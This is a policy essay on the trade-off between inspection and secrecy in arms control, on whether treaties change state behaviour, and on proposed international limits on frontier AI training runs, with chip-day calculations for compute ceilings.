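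But Saddam also lived in the palaces, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Inspectors needed to question the staff of Iraq's Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes, but the office also guarded Saddam. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind.

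This pattern is good evidence that Saddam's fear for his own safety motivated much of the obstruction. According to Coe and Vaynman, Koblentz found nothing to support the usual explanation, that Iraq kept its rivals unsure about its weapons to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman's further claim that the war would have been avoided without the trade-off is less certain. It assumes that the United States wanted to remove Saddam mainly because of his weapons. If American leaders had other reasons, proof that he had disarmed might not have saved him. Saddam also planned to resume the programmes, so permanent inspections would have been unwelcome to him even if none of the inspectors had been spies.

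### Why the powers limited battleships but not aircraft

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships in the Washington and London treaties but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty concluded in 1932 that inspections were unnecessary for counting ships or measuring their guns. Spies could miss a ship slightly over the weight limit, but the Admiralty thought they would notice one far over it.

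Land and air forces were much harder to monitor from outside. Conscription gave a country trained men it could quickly call up, and an aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers. The powers knew that close supervision could work, because Allied inspectors had monitored Germany successfully after 1919. France insisted on it for any wider agreement, but Britain refused to let inspectors in. Britain's stocks of some war materials were dangerously low, and ministers feared that if France found out, it would no longer believe that Britain could keep its 1925 Locarno promise to protect it from Germany. The United States worried that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about the defences of the Philippines.

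The contrast between warships and other forces fits the theory well, but the powers disagreed about more than inspection. France wanted Germany to remain weaker, while Germany wanted equal treatment, and inspectors could not have settled that dispute.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the interwar, Cold War and Iraqi arms races account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over the past two centuries. These cases are therefore important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the spending safer inspections would have prevented.

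### Three inspections or seven

American and Soviet officials recognised the problem early. In a 1951 estimate found by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. In public, the United States usually asked for inspections and the Soviet Union refused them. Some of these offers were insincere. The United States would not have considered the inspections safe for itself, but it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame.

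The best-known dispute concerned underground nuclear tests, which seismic stations could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The United States and Britain wanted to inspect some of the suspicious sites. The Soviet Union considered compulsory inspections a form of espionage, and a secret American paper of 1963 concluded that the Soviets mainly feared visits would reveal military targets. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. The Americans had been asking for eight to ten, and in early 1963 they came down to seven.

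The remaining gap between three and seven inspections could have made a difference to detection. Suppose seismic stations recorded 20 suspicious events a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors sent to the right place always found proof. Three inspections at randomly chosen sites would have a 60 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 92 per cent chance. If only one of the 20 events were a test, the chances would fall to 15 and 35 per cent. Neither three nor seven inspections would reliably have caught a lone test, but a military programme usually needs several.

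The two governments never agreed on how many inspections to allow, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests, as the theory would predict. Kennedy also had to consider a sceptical Senate. Coe and Vaynman accept that domestic politics often made verification harder, but they argue that if inspections had carried no security risk, the two countries could have adopted whatever level satisfied the most suspicious politicians.

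### Did satellites make SALT possible?

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles and bombers, with extensive on-site inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and a senior American official later admitted that the inspections were no more acceptable to the Americans. The United States dropped its demand for on-site inspections in the SALT talks a few years later. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, and point out that SALT limited launchers, which satellites could count, whereas the 1964 proposal had covered the missiles themselves.

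*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the same change differently, even though Vaynman is an author of both articles. By 1962 American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but it had difficulty telling the space programme from the missile programme because both used the same rockets and launch sites. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had become larger and took off from well-known sites with extensive equipment around them. American analysts could then easily tell the two apart.

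The two explanations are compatible, since monitoring still required photographs of the silos. But the 1962 intelligence suggests that better cameras would not have been enough if the two kinds of rocket had continued to look alike. Monitoring is also only part of the explanation. The Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than the United States in 1964, so a freeze would have kept it behind.

Even when a government has good intelligence of its own, treaty monitoring can provide evidence that it can show to allies or to the accused state without revealing how its spies and satellites work. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Egel and Vaynman (2021) write in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that information from these flights was critical to the American response to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014.

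### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Almost every military technology has some civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this matters for arms control in two ways. If military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones, a rival needs more information to detect cheating. If the armed forces and the economy use the technology widely, an inspector can learn far more than the agreement covers. For example, an inspector checking a drone factory for armed models might also learn about the country's other military drones or discover a valuable commercial design.

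They classified 24 technologies on both dimensions. Some changed category over time, which gave them 29 episodes to study.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: few technical obstacles | Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspectors |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements need intrusive inspections, but states can tolerate them | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites since 1970: agreements almost always fail |

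Nuclear technology shows why it matters how widely a technology is used. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so its purpose is hard to judge from outside. But most of a country's military secrets are elsewhere, so states without nuclear weapons accepted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the agency would steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections could reassure the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb, giving the Soviets less reason to attack.

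An international agency can also reduce the trade-off by reporting only whether a state has complied. Both sides have to trust the agency to report violations and keep everything else secret. The CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows how an agency can lose that trust.

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technology that is widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Five of their episodes fall in this zone, and only one produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated. Their most detailed example is anti-satellite weapons. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the Carter administration sought a ban in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle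 was not a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for Moscow to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal information about American satellites and create an unacceptable risk.

The talks under Carter are the better evidence, because his administration wanted a ban. Reagan's administration wanted to test its own anti-satellite weapon, which gave it a reason to call a ban unverifiable. Both sides later halted such tests without signing an agreement, and this worked partly because each could see when the other destroyed a satellite. Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest that, in the dead zone, states should limit what rivals do with a technology instead of what they possess. Under such limits, however, others can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

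The findings rest on only five episodes. Governments have had little time to negotiate over cyber weapons and drones, and some may not have wanted to. The findings are therefore a better guide to the problems negotiators will face than to whether they can overcome them. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too, but their argument concerns software and may not apply to the chips it runs on.

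### An X-ray at the factory gate

The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were smaller than those in silos and travelled on mobile launchers, which could move at night to avoid satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, which it saw as a way for the United States to learn the weaknesses of Soviet weapons.

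As a treaty became more likely, American officials considered what Soviet inspectors might learn in the United States, for example about stealth technology. They nicknamed the inspection proposal "Fruit Loops" because it would have let inspectors demand to see even the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections.

One Soviet factory was especially hard to monitor. It had made the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and now made the SS-25, which the treaty would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages, so they looked alike in their canisters. Letting American inspectors open every canister would have revealed too much about the SS-25, so the United States designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate. It measured the second stage, which differed in size, without showing the inspectors the rest of the missile. Soviet officials watched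 its use closely and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

The treaty allowed inspectors to count the missiles initially, watch their destruction and check that bases had closed. Each side could also carry out up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15 and later 10. In 1963 the same two countries had failed to agree on whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. All inspections under the treaty ended after 13 years, which Vaynman and Volpe point out limited how much each side could learn about the other's forces over the long term.

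Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about secrecy. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 on forces in Europe, the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors would see the poor state of Soviet divisions. The political leaders overruled him. They had concluded that the military was mainly hiding waste and incompetence, which was embarrassing but hardly dangerous. By 1987 the Soviet Union was offering to let inspectors inside its missile factories, although the Americans had asked only to station them at the gates.

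The scanner made inspection safer, as the theory requires. The Soviet change of mind is harder to interpret because Gorbachev's government also wanted an agreement much more than earlier ones had. Akhromeyev and the political leaders were judging the same divisions and inspections. If leaders who want a treaty are more willing to believe that inspections are safe, the trade-off explains less than it appears to, and a change of leader explains more.

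### Can political upheaval help?

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that political change in a rival state makes arms control more likely, even when nobody knows what the change will bring. She calls such change political volatility, which includes new leaders, cabinet changes and public unrest if these might alter foreign policy. Vaynman thinks the resulting uncertainty can give states a reason to negotiate, whereas most theories treat it as an obstacle to cooperation.

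Suppose a government is 90 per cent sure that its rival would cheat on any agreement, and so sees no point in one. Then a new leader takes over in the rival state, and the government lowers its estimate to 60 per cent. It still expects cheating, but may now think a treaty worth trying if strict monitoring would limit the damage. Vaynman calls this "risking". Another government might put the chance of cheating at only 10 per cent and be content with an informal understanding. If unrest in the rival state raises that estimate to 40 per cent, the government may want written rules and some exchange of information, which Vaynman calls "hedging".

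Vaynman's main example is the INF Treaty. In September 1987 Reagan met with his advisers to settle how much verification to demand. They disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's loss of popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in the 1986 midterm elections. She concludes that doubts on both sides probably helped produce the treaty.

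A simpler explanation is that Gorbachev had spent two years showing that he wanted one. The years before he took power don't fit her argument well either. Three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and the missile talks broke down in the middle of that period. But she claims only that volatility helps on average, and she tests this using about 225 agreements reached since 1713. She counts any written agreement that spells out its rules as formal, whether or not it is legally binding. Her results are therefore more relevant to the value of written terms and monitoring than to the value of ratification.

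Friendly governments have a reason to write down the restraint they already expect from each other, because a later government may not be as restrained. Bunn made much the same argument in 1990. But when the 1991 coup attempt made the Soviet future even more uncertain, it led to the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, which were neither signed nor inspected. This was probably because negotiating inspections would have taken too long.

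## Does a binding promise change what states do?

The INF Treaty combined a legal promise with inspections, while the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives had neither. When a treaty has both, it is hard to tell which one changed states' behavior. But either can exist without the other, and all four combinations have occurred.

| | Inspections | No inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | INF Treaty (1987); New START until 2020 | Biological Weapons Convention (1972); Moscow Treaty (2002) |
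| Not legally binding | Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (1991–92) |

Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention showed that a legal promise alone does not stop a government that wants a weapon and expects to hide it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The Obama administration treated the deal's terms as political commitments, yet inspectors found that Iran was keeping to its main limits when President Trump abandoned the deal in 2018. Inspections can evidently work without a ratified text, although Iran also had legal duties to inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

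*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) defines "hard" law as a combination of precise terms, legally binding obligations and some delegation of authority to a third party. States often prefer softer arrangements, with vaguer terms, weaker obligations or less delegation. Of these three features, only the obligation depends on a text being binding. An informal agreement can be as precise as a treaty and can also give a role to an outside body.

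### What ratification might add

One argument for ratification is that the political effort it requires makes it a credible signal. Suppose that effort outweighs the benefits of the agreement until a government has been a member for three years. A government that means to stay for ten years gains by ratifying, while one that expects to leave after two has no reason to ratify. Ratification therefore gives a rival some evidence of how long the government intends to stay. It is much weaker evidence about secret cheating, because a cheat may gain more from the treaty than an honest member does. It is also weak evidence if ratifying is easy, as it was for Soviet leaders, whose legislature approved whatever they sent it.

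Other governments do seem to draw conclusions from treaty membership. Kaplow (2015) estimated how strongly states supported non-proliferation from the treaties and international organisations they had joined. Among states that pursued nuclear weapons, those that appeared more supportive were less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their nuclear facilities. Membership may therefore help a state reassure its adversaries even while it is pursuing nuclear weapons.

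Ratification may also help a commitment outlast the government that made it. In *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991), Charles Lipson writes that treaties make promises more credible by staking a nation's reputation on them. A less formal pledge may not even bind the rest of the government that gives it. The State Department conditionally promised in March 1981 not to undercut SALT II, but the administration argued about the promise for another year, and it never bound Congress.

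But a ratified treaty only partly constrains later governments. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty and Trump left the INF Treaty, each after six months' notice and without a Senate vote. In both cases, the legal form gave the other side a warning and made the withdrawal public. A treaty may also provide little assurance if a state has a poor reputation because, as Lipson notes, a government already known for breaking its word has little reputation left to lose.

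The third argument is that a treaty draws a sharper line between compliance and breach. Lipson gives the example of American and Israeli intelligence agencies, which share information while spying on each other. The two countries have signed informal accords since 1951 to clarify what is allowed, but it can still be hard to tell a serious violation from what Lipson calls "normal cheating". That difficulty comes from vague terms and secrecy, and making the accords legally binding would not remove it. The Moscow Treaty, for example, was binding but did not define a warhead.

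### Why governments choose informality

Informal agreements are the most common kind of international cooperation, according to Lipson, and governments choose them for the same features that make them less reliable. Governments can conclude these agreements quickly and quietly, revise them easily and avoid a fight over ratification.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how valuable an informal, secret promise can be. Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, on condition that Moscow kept the assurance secret. A treaty would have required President Kennedy to defend the trade before the Senate and his NATO allies, and would have taken far longer than the crisis allowed.

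Informal agreements can also help states settle on unequal terms. Koremenos (2011) cites the legal scholar Jacob Cogan's argument that such agreements can give some states more authority than others when nobody can acknowledge the difference formally. This may help when one rival is stronger but the weaker one insists on public equality. A treaty, by contrast, can face pressure for equal terms, as the Jackson Amendment's demand for equal numbers shows.

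Secrecy also weakens an agreement. A government can break a private promise without much public embarrassment, and legislators cannot defend an understanding they have never seen. If American and Russian envoys did reach a handshake agreement in February 2026, either government could later deny that it existed. Guzman, a legal scholar, finds it puzzling that states so often choose soft law or leave out monitoring when promises between them are already hard to enforce. Part of the reason must be that governments do not always want to be bound by their promises. A state unsure of its rival, or of its own future needs, may prefer a weak agreement to a strong one that it would regret.

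These arguments are hard to test. Koremenos wrote in 2011 that she knew of no systematic test of the claims by Lipson and by Downs and Rocke about when cooperation is best left informal. Vaynman's 2026 study of arms-control agreements does not isolate legal form, because it counts some non-binding agreements as formal.

### What happened when both sides had ratified

The laws of war come closer to a test of the promise itself, because ratification makes relatively little difference to what enemies know about each other. A country usually finds out when its enemy bombs a city or uses poison gas, whether or not they have signed a treaty. Some treaties do give enemies more information, notably the Geneva Conventions, which provide for neutral visits to prisoners.

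Morrow and Jo (2006) compiled data on how well states obeyed the laws of war in the twentieth century. They rated each side's conduct toward each enemy in each war on nine issues, including chemical weapons and the treatment of prisoners. The wars run from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991, according to The New Rambler's *Gaming the Laws of War*. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), Morrow concluded from these data that ratification by both sides strengthens reciprocity, meaning each side's conduct depends more closely on its enemy's.

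Morrow's longer account, *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), reports that responses to the enemy's conduct were between 28 and 162 per cent stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty than when one or neither had. Among the 947 cases that Morrow could rate from direct evidence, compliance was full in 41 per cent, high in 32 per cent, low in 21 per cent and absent in 6 per cent. He analysed these levels with ordered probit, a statistical method for outcomes that can be ranked but not measured on an even scale, and corrected for the effect of each side's conduct on the other's.

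War was not much more restrained when both sides had ratified a treaty, though full compliance was somewhat more likely. Morrow attributes the difference to deterrence, since a side that expects retaliation has less reason to commit the first violation. Apart from this deterrent effect, ratification made little difference to how non-democracies behaved. Democracies behaved better when they had ratified, and democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of all. Aerial bombing accounts for about a third of the extra violations by these non-ratifying democracies, because democracies carried out most of the major bombing campaigns and no treaty has ever governed aerial bombing.

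The result depends heavily on Morrow's statistical adjustments. In simple tables, states behaved much the same whether or not they had ratified. Reciprocity was about as strong when neither side had ratified as when both had, and weakest when only one had. Morrow explains that the simple tables mix together issues with different treaties and different opportunities for violations. This is reasonable, but the evidence that joint ratification matters therefore comes from his model, not the raw figures.

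One simple comparison looks more favourable to treaties. Morrow groups together four issues, including chemical weapons and bombing, on which individual soldiers have little scope to break the rules without orders. On these issues, both sides complied fully in 57 per cent of cases (59 of 104) when both had ratified, and in 37 per cent (44 of 119) when neither had. But all the bombing cases are in the unratified group, so part of the gap may arise because armies have often found gas less useful than bombing.

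Once a violation had occurred on these four issues, joint ratification no longer improved compliance. On the other four issues Morrow compared, where ordinary soldiers can easily break the rules, joint ratification was associated with better overall conduct even after violations began. This is somewhat surprising, because stronger reciprocity should be dangerous when a government cannot tell a deliberate breach from a soldier's misconduct. Tit-for-tat players face the same problem when they mistake a satellite launch for a missile test.

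Morrow's evidence about clearer legal limits is also mixed. He expected states to respond more strongly to clear violations than to disputed ones. They did when at least one side had not ratified the treaty, but not when both had. But he found only ten disputed violations when both sides had ratified, too few to show much.

Research on whether the laws of war change behaviour has produced conflicting results, as Chilton notes in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*. His survey experiment gave qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect the enemy to do the same. That fits Morrow's findings, and it suggests that a binding promise works mainly because each side learns which rules the other has accepted. If so, a binding arms-control treaty would change behaviour less when neither side can detect the other's violations.

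### Who joins, and who would have held back anyway

Comparing a treaty's members with other states can be misleading, because states choose whether to join. This selection effect can make a useless treaty look successful or hide the benefits of a good one.

In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 60 have little interest in a certain weapon and 40 want it. Without a treaty, 5 per cent of the 60 and 50 per cent of the 40 would build it. In the first case, the treaty has no effect, and most of its members had little interest in the weapon. In the second, allies press the states that want the weapon to join, and the treaty cuts their chance of building it from 50 to 20 per cent.

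| | Members | Members that build | Non-members | Non-members that build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless treaty | 40 uninterested, 10 interested | 2 + 5 = 7 (14%) | 20 uninterested, 30 interested | 1 + 15 = 16 (32%) |
| Effective treaty | 20 uninterested, 30 interested | 1 + 6 = 7 (14%) | 40 uninterested, 10 interested | 2 + 5 = 7 (14%) |

The useless treaty seems to cut the rate by more than half, while the effective one seems to do nothing, although it has stopped nine states from building the weapon. A researcher who knew which states were interested in the weapon could compare only those states and correctly estimate the effect of both treaties, but governments have good reason to hide their interest.

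Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, found direct evidence of selection. They studied all 109 states eligible to join regional nuclear-weapon-free zones, using event history analysis, which estimates how conditions affect a state's chance of ratifying at a given time. States with nuclear-related resources or a history of military conflict were less likely to ratify. These are the states most likely to want a bomb, so the zones resemble the first treaty in the table. But states that expected conflict with the nuclear powers were more likely to ratify, possibly because those powers can promise not to use nuclear weapons against members of a zone.

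The direction of the bias is hard to guess for other treaties because states join for different reasons. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* groups scholars' explanations under national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that depend on membership, and domestic politics. A state that joins because it sees no need for nuclear weapons would probably have gone without them anyway, but one that joins under pressure, or to get help with nuclear power, might not have.

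### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Researchers have studied the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than any other arms-control treaty, but they still disagree about its effect. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 quantitative studies in 2016. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

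Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to allow for selection by accounting for states' general willingness to join treaties, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but a state's record on other treaties is an imperfect guide to how much it wants the bomb. A government that readily joins trade and environmental agreements may still feel threatened by a nuclear-armed neighbour.

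Comparison is also difficult because almost every country has joined the treaty and few have ever tried to build nuclear weapons. Israel, India and Pakistan had strong reasons both to stay out and to build them. It is hard to determine statistically whether they stayed out because they wanted the bomb, or whether being outside the treaty made them feel freer to build it.

Even a convincing estimate of the treaty's effect would not isolate the effect of the legal promise. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, members must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. That could be due to the inspections, the promise, or the punishment that members expect if inspectors find a violation. North Korea announced its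 withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006, so the legal commitment did not stop it, but leaving made its intentions much more obvious.

### When obedience proves little

States obey most of their treaties most of the time. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that this does not show that treaties work, because compliance is often high only as a result of states writing treaties that require little of them. They were answering scholars who held that states usually comply without much enforcement, and that most breaches come from problems such as poor administration, which call for better management rather than punishment. A treaty's depth is how far it requires a state to depart from what it would otherwise have done.

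Suppose a country has 100 missiles and plans to retire five. It would comply fully with a treaty that set a limit of 95, but the treaty would have no effect. A treaty with a limit of 60 might lead the country to stop at 70, which would violate the treaty by ten missiles but leave the country with 25 fewer than it had planned. Compliance alone is therefore a poor measure of a treaty's effect.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 is close to the first of these. The ABM Treaty was deeper, at least by the late 1990s. The Soviet violation at Krasnoyarsk did not make it worse than the Moscow Treaty, which neither side broke.

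Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that a deeper treaty usually offers more to a state that cheats. Easy compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that a deep one would last without enforcement. To offset the temptation, a legal promise would have to make cheating much more damaging to the cheater, and Morrow's results do not suggest that it usually does.

### Promises in the laboratory

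Experiments avoid the selection effect because the researchers decide who gets to make a promise. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) studied whether people can restrain themselves without an outside authority. Its experiments imitated a shared resource such as a fishery. Groups of eight students repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one, whose returns fell when the group put in too much. Each student could gain by putting more into the shared investment, but the group lost if everyone did.

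In the version where students had the most tokens to invest, groups that could not talk earned about a fifth of what the common resource could have yielded. A single discussion raised this to a little over half, and a discussion before every round raised it to almost three-quarters, even though students still chose privately and nobody could enforce what they had agreed. After paying for the fines, groups that could fine one another but not talk did worse than groups that could do neither. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, keeping about nine-tenths of the possible gains.

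Many other experiments support this. Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis of them, *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation. A typical participant who could communicate therefore cooperated more than roughly five-sixths of those who could not. Face-to-face discussion raised cooperation more than twice as much as written messages did.

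These results show that a promise can change behaviour even when no one can enforce it. They do not show whether legal form matters, because none of the students ratified anything. A treaty between rival powers is also a promise without an outside enforcer. The experiments support talking to a rival before trying to match its conduct, which governments can do with or without a treaty.

The size of the effect probably does not carry over to states, for much the same reasons as in the experiments on Osgood's plan. The students also had to keep only the promises they had made themselves, whereas a foreign minister's promise depends on a defence ministry and on whoever wins the next election, who may have had no part in making it. Governments expect to deal with each other for decades, so they may care more about their reputations than the students did, which would make them more likely to keep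 a promise. An experiment that lasts an hour or two cannot measure how large that difference is.

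## What would a negotiated limit on frontier training runs contain?

The SALT negotiators limited launchers, rather than the warheads that would do the damage, because satellites could count launchers. Drafters of a limit on AI training face a similar choice. Governments worry about what a model might do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A treaty could instead limit training compute, the chips that supply it, or research into using it more efficiently. Recent proposals differ mainly in which of these they emphasise.

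### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would keep the ban until researchers can build such systems safely, which they think might take decades.

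The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits any training run of more than 10^24 FLOP. A developer would need approval for a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could do smaller runs without telling anyone. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could use more than 10^23 FLOP of further training to modify one. The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues describe all these numbers as guesses that need more study.

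Companies already train models above the ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set a higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, and models above it face extra safety and reporting duties but no ban.

Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling partly because nobody knows how much training compute it takes to produce a dangerous model. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what originally took 2.7 × 10^25. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, which is probably its most contentious provision.

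The United States and China would run the agreement through a two-member council that acts only when both agree. Other states could join, and would have a strong reason to, because members would not sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders. A developer seeking approval for a medium-sized run would show its code and data to the treaty's technical staff. It would then need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. Either government could therefore stop such a run by a company from the other country.

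A country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order closer monitoring, demand that the country give up chips or call for sanctions. But the council needs consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. A separate article would restrain those two by letting any member act alone. As a last resort, that member could sabotage, seize or bomb another state's AI hardware, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think a clear threat deters better. The threat seems credible against a small state with one secret data centre, but much less credible against a state with nuclear weapons.

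Withdrawal would take 12 months' notice, twice what the INF Treaty required. Before leaving, the departing state would also have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. A government that wanted to leave to train bigger models would have strong reason to refuse to give these up. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let Washington and Beijing permanently shut down each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

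They also accept that no government is ready to sign. They sketch a slower path in which the two leaders first make a joint declaration, advance notice of large training runs follows, and the ban comes only after the two countries have tested ways to verify it.

### A pause built into the chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explain in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that the pause would control what kind of chip factories may produce.

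The plan relies on a difference between training and inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions. Training changes the model's internal values, or weights, while inference only reads them. Engineers can therefore design a chip that runs an approved model quickly but is of little use for training a new one. In the extreme case, they build the weights into the circuits.

Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. States would monitor the older chips and gradually retire them. Holliday told Nautilus that the pause might last ten years and that the plan assumes the United States and China both want one if each can confirm that the other is pausing. According to the English version of the three authors' article, in Mint, scientists could keep some training-capable chips for declared research at internationally governed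 sites. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the prospect of future losses is meant to deter cheating.

Hardwired chips already exist on a small scale. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites the Taalas HC1, which has the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 built in, a far smaller model than those at the frontier. Its maker claims it produces up to 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. Hardwiring has had limited commercial appeal because companies replace their best models so often. Eichengreen and colleagues point out that a pause would remove this drawback.

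The wider market for inference chips helps the plan less than it appears to. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* reports that Nvidia paid $20 billion for the inference business of Groq, a chip company, and that AMD is working with Cerebras to generate answers faster. But *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the Cerebras chip as a training chip. Manufacturers want chips that are good at inference, but the pause requires chips that are bad at training and stay that way after an owner tries to modify them. A treaty would have to define that property and test for it.

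Eichengreen and colleagues warn that the pause could also turn the companies whose models won approval into privileged monopolists, which governments would have to regulate.

### Tools for slowing down

At the end of July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asks governments for tools to slow AI development. It does not propose a fixed cap, so others have had to work out what the tools might be.

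In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government first specify when automated AI research becomes dangerous. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would offer them incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that pacing AI research would do more good than harm, but they recommend developing verification technology now because governments that distrust each other could not reach an agreement later without it.

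AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a blunter measure, a temporary ban on improving frontier models. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to use all their computing power for inference.

The researcher Nathan Lambert objects, in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, that nobody can measure the frontier that governments are supposed to pace. This is a serious problem for an international agreement because two governments could argue for months about whether a system had begun to automate research, as Washington and Moscow argued about whether the SS-25 was a new missile. A FLOP limit is easier to apply, but it may be a poor guide to danger.

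### From FLOP to chips and days

Inspectors see chips and electricity meters, so they need to convert a compute threshold into numbers of chips and days. For example, the MIRI ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* rates Google's Ironwood chip at 2,307 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so the assumed speed here is 40 per cent of the rated speed.

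useful speed = 2,307 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 9.2 × 10^14 operations a second

work per day = 9.2 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 8 × 10^19 operations

chip-days needed = 10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^19) ≈ 12,500

A thousand Ironwoods would therefore reach the ceiling in twelve and a half days. The table repeats the calculation for two slower chips.

| Chip | Rated speed (trillion operations a second) | Chip-days for 10^24 FLOP | Time with 1,000 chips | Time with 100,000 chips |
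|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 43,400 | 43 days | 10 hours |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 29,300 | 29 days | 7 hours |
| Google Ironwood | 2,307 | 12,500 | 12.5 days | 3 hours |

These times depend heavily on the assumptions. Training with 8-bit numbers roughly halves the time. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50 per cent of rated speed, so they expect 1,000 H100s to need only about 12 days.

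The ceiling is also far below today's frontier. Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If those chips were about as fast as Ironwoods, five months of training would use roughly 10^27 FLOP, about a thousand times the MIRI ceiling.

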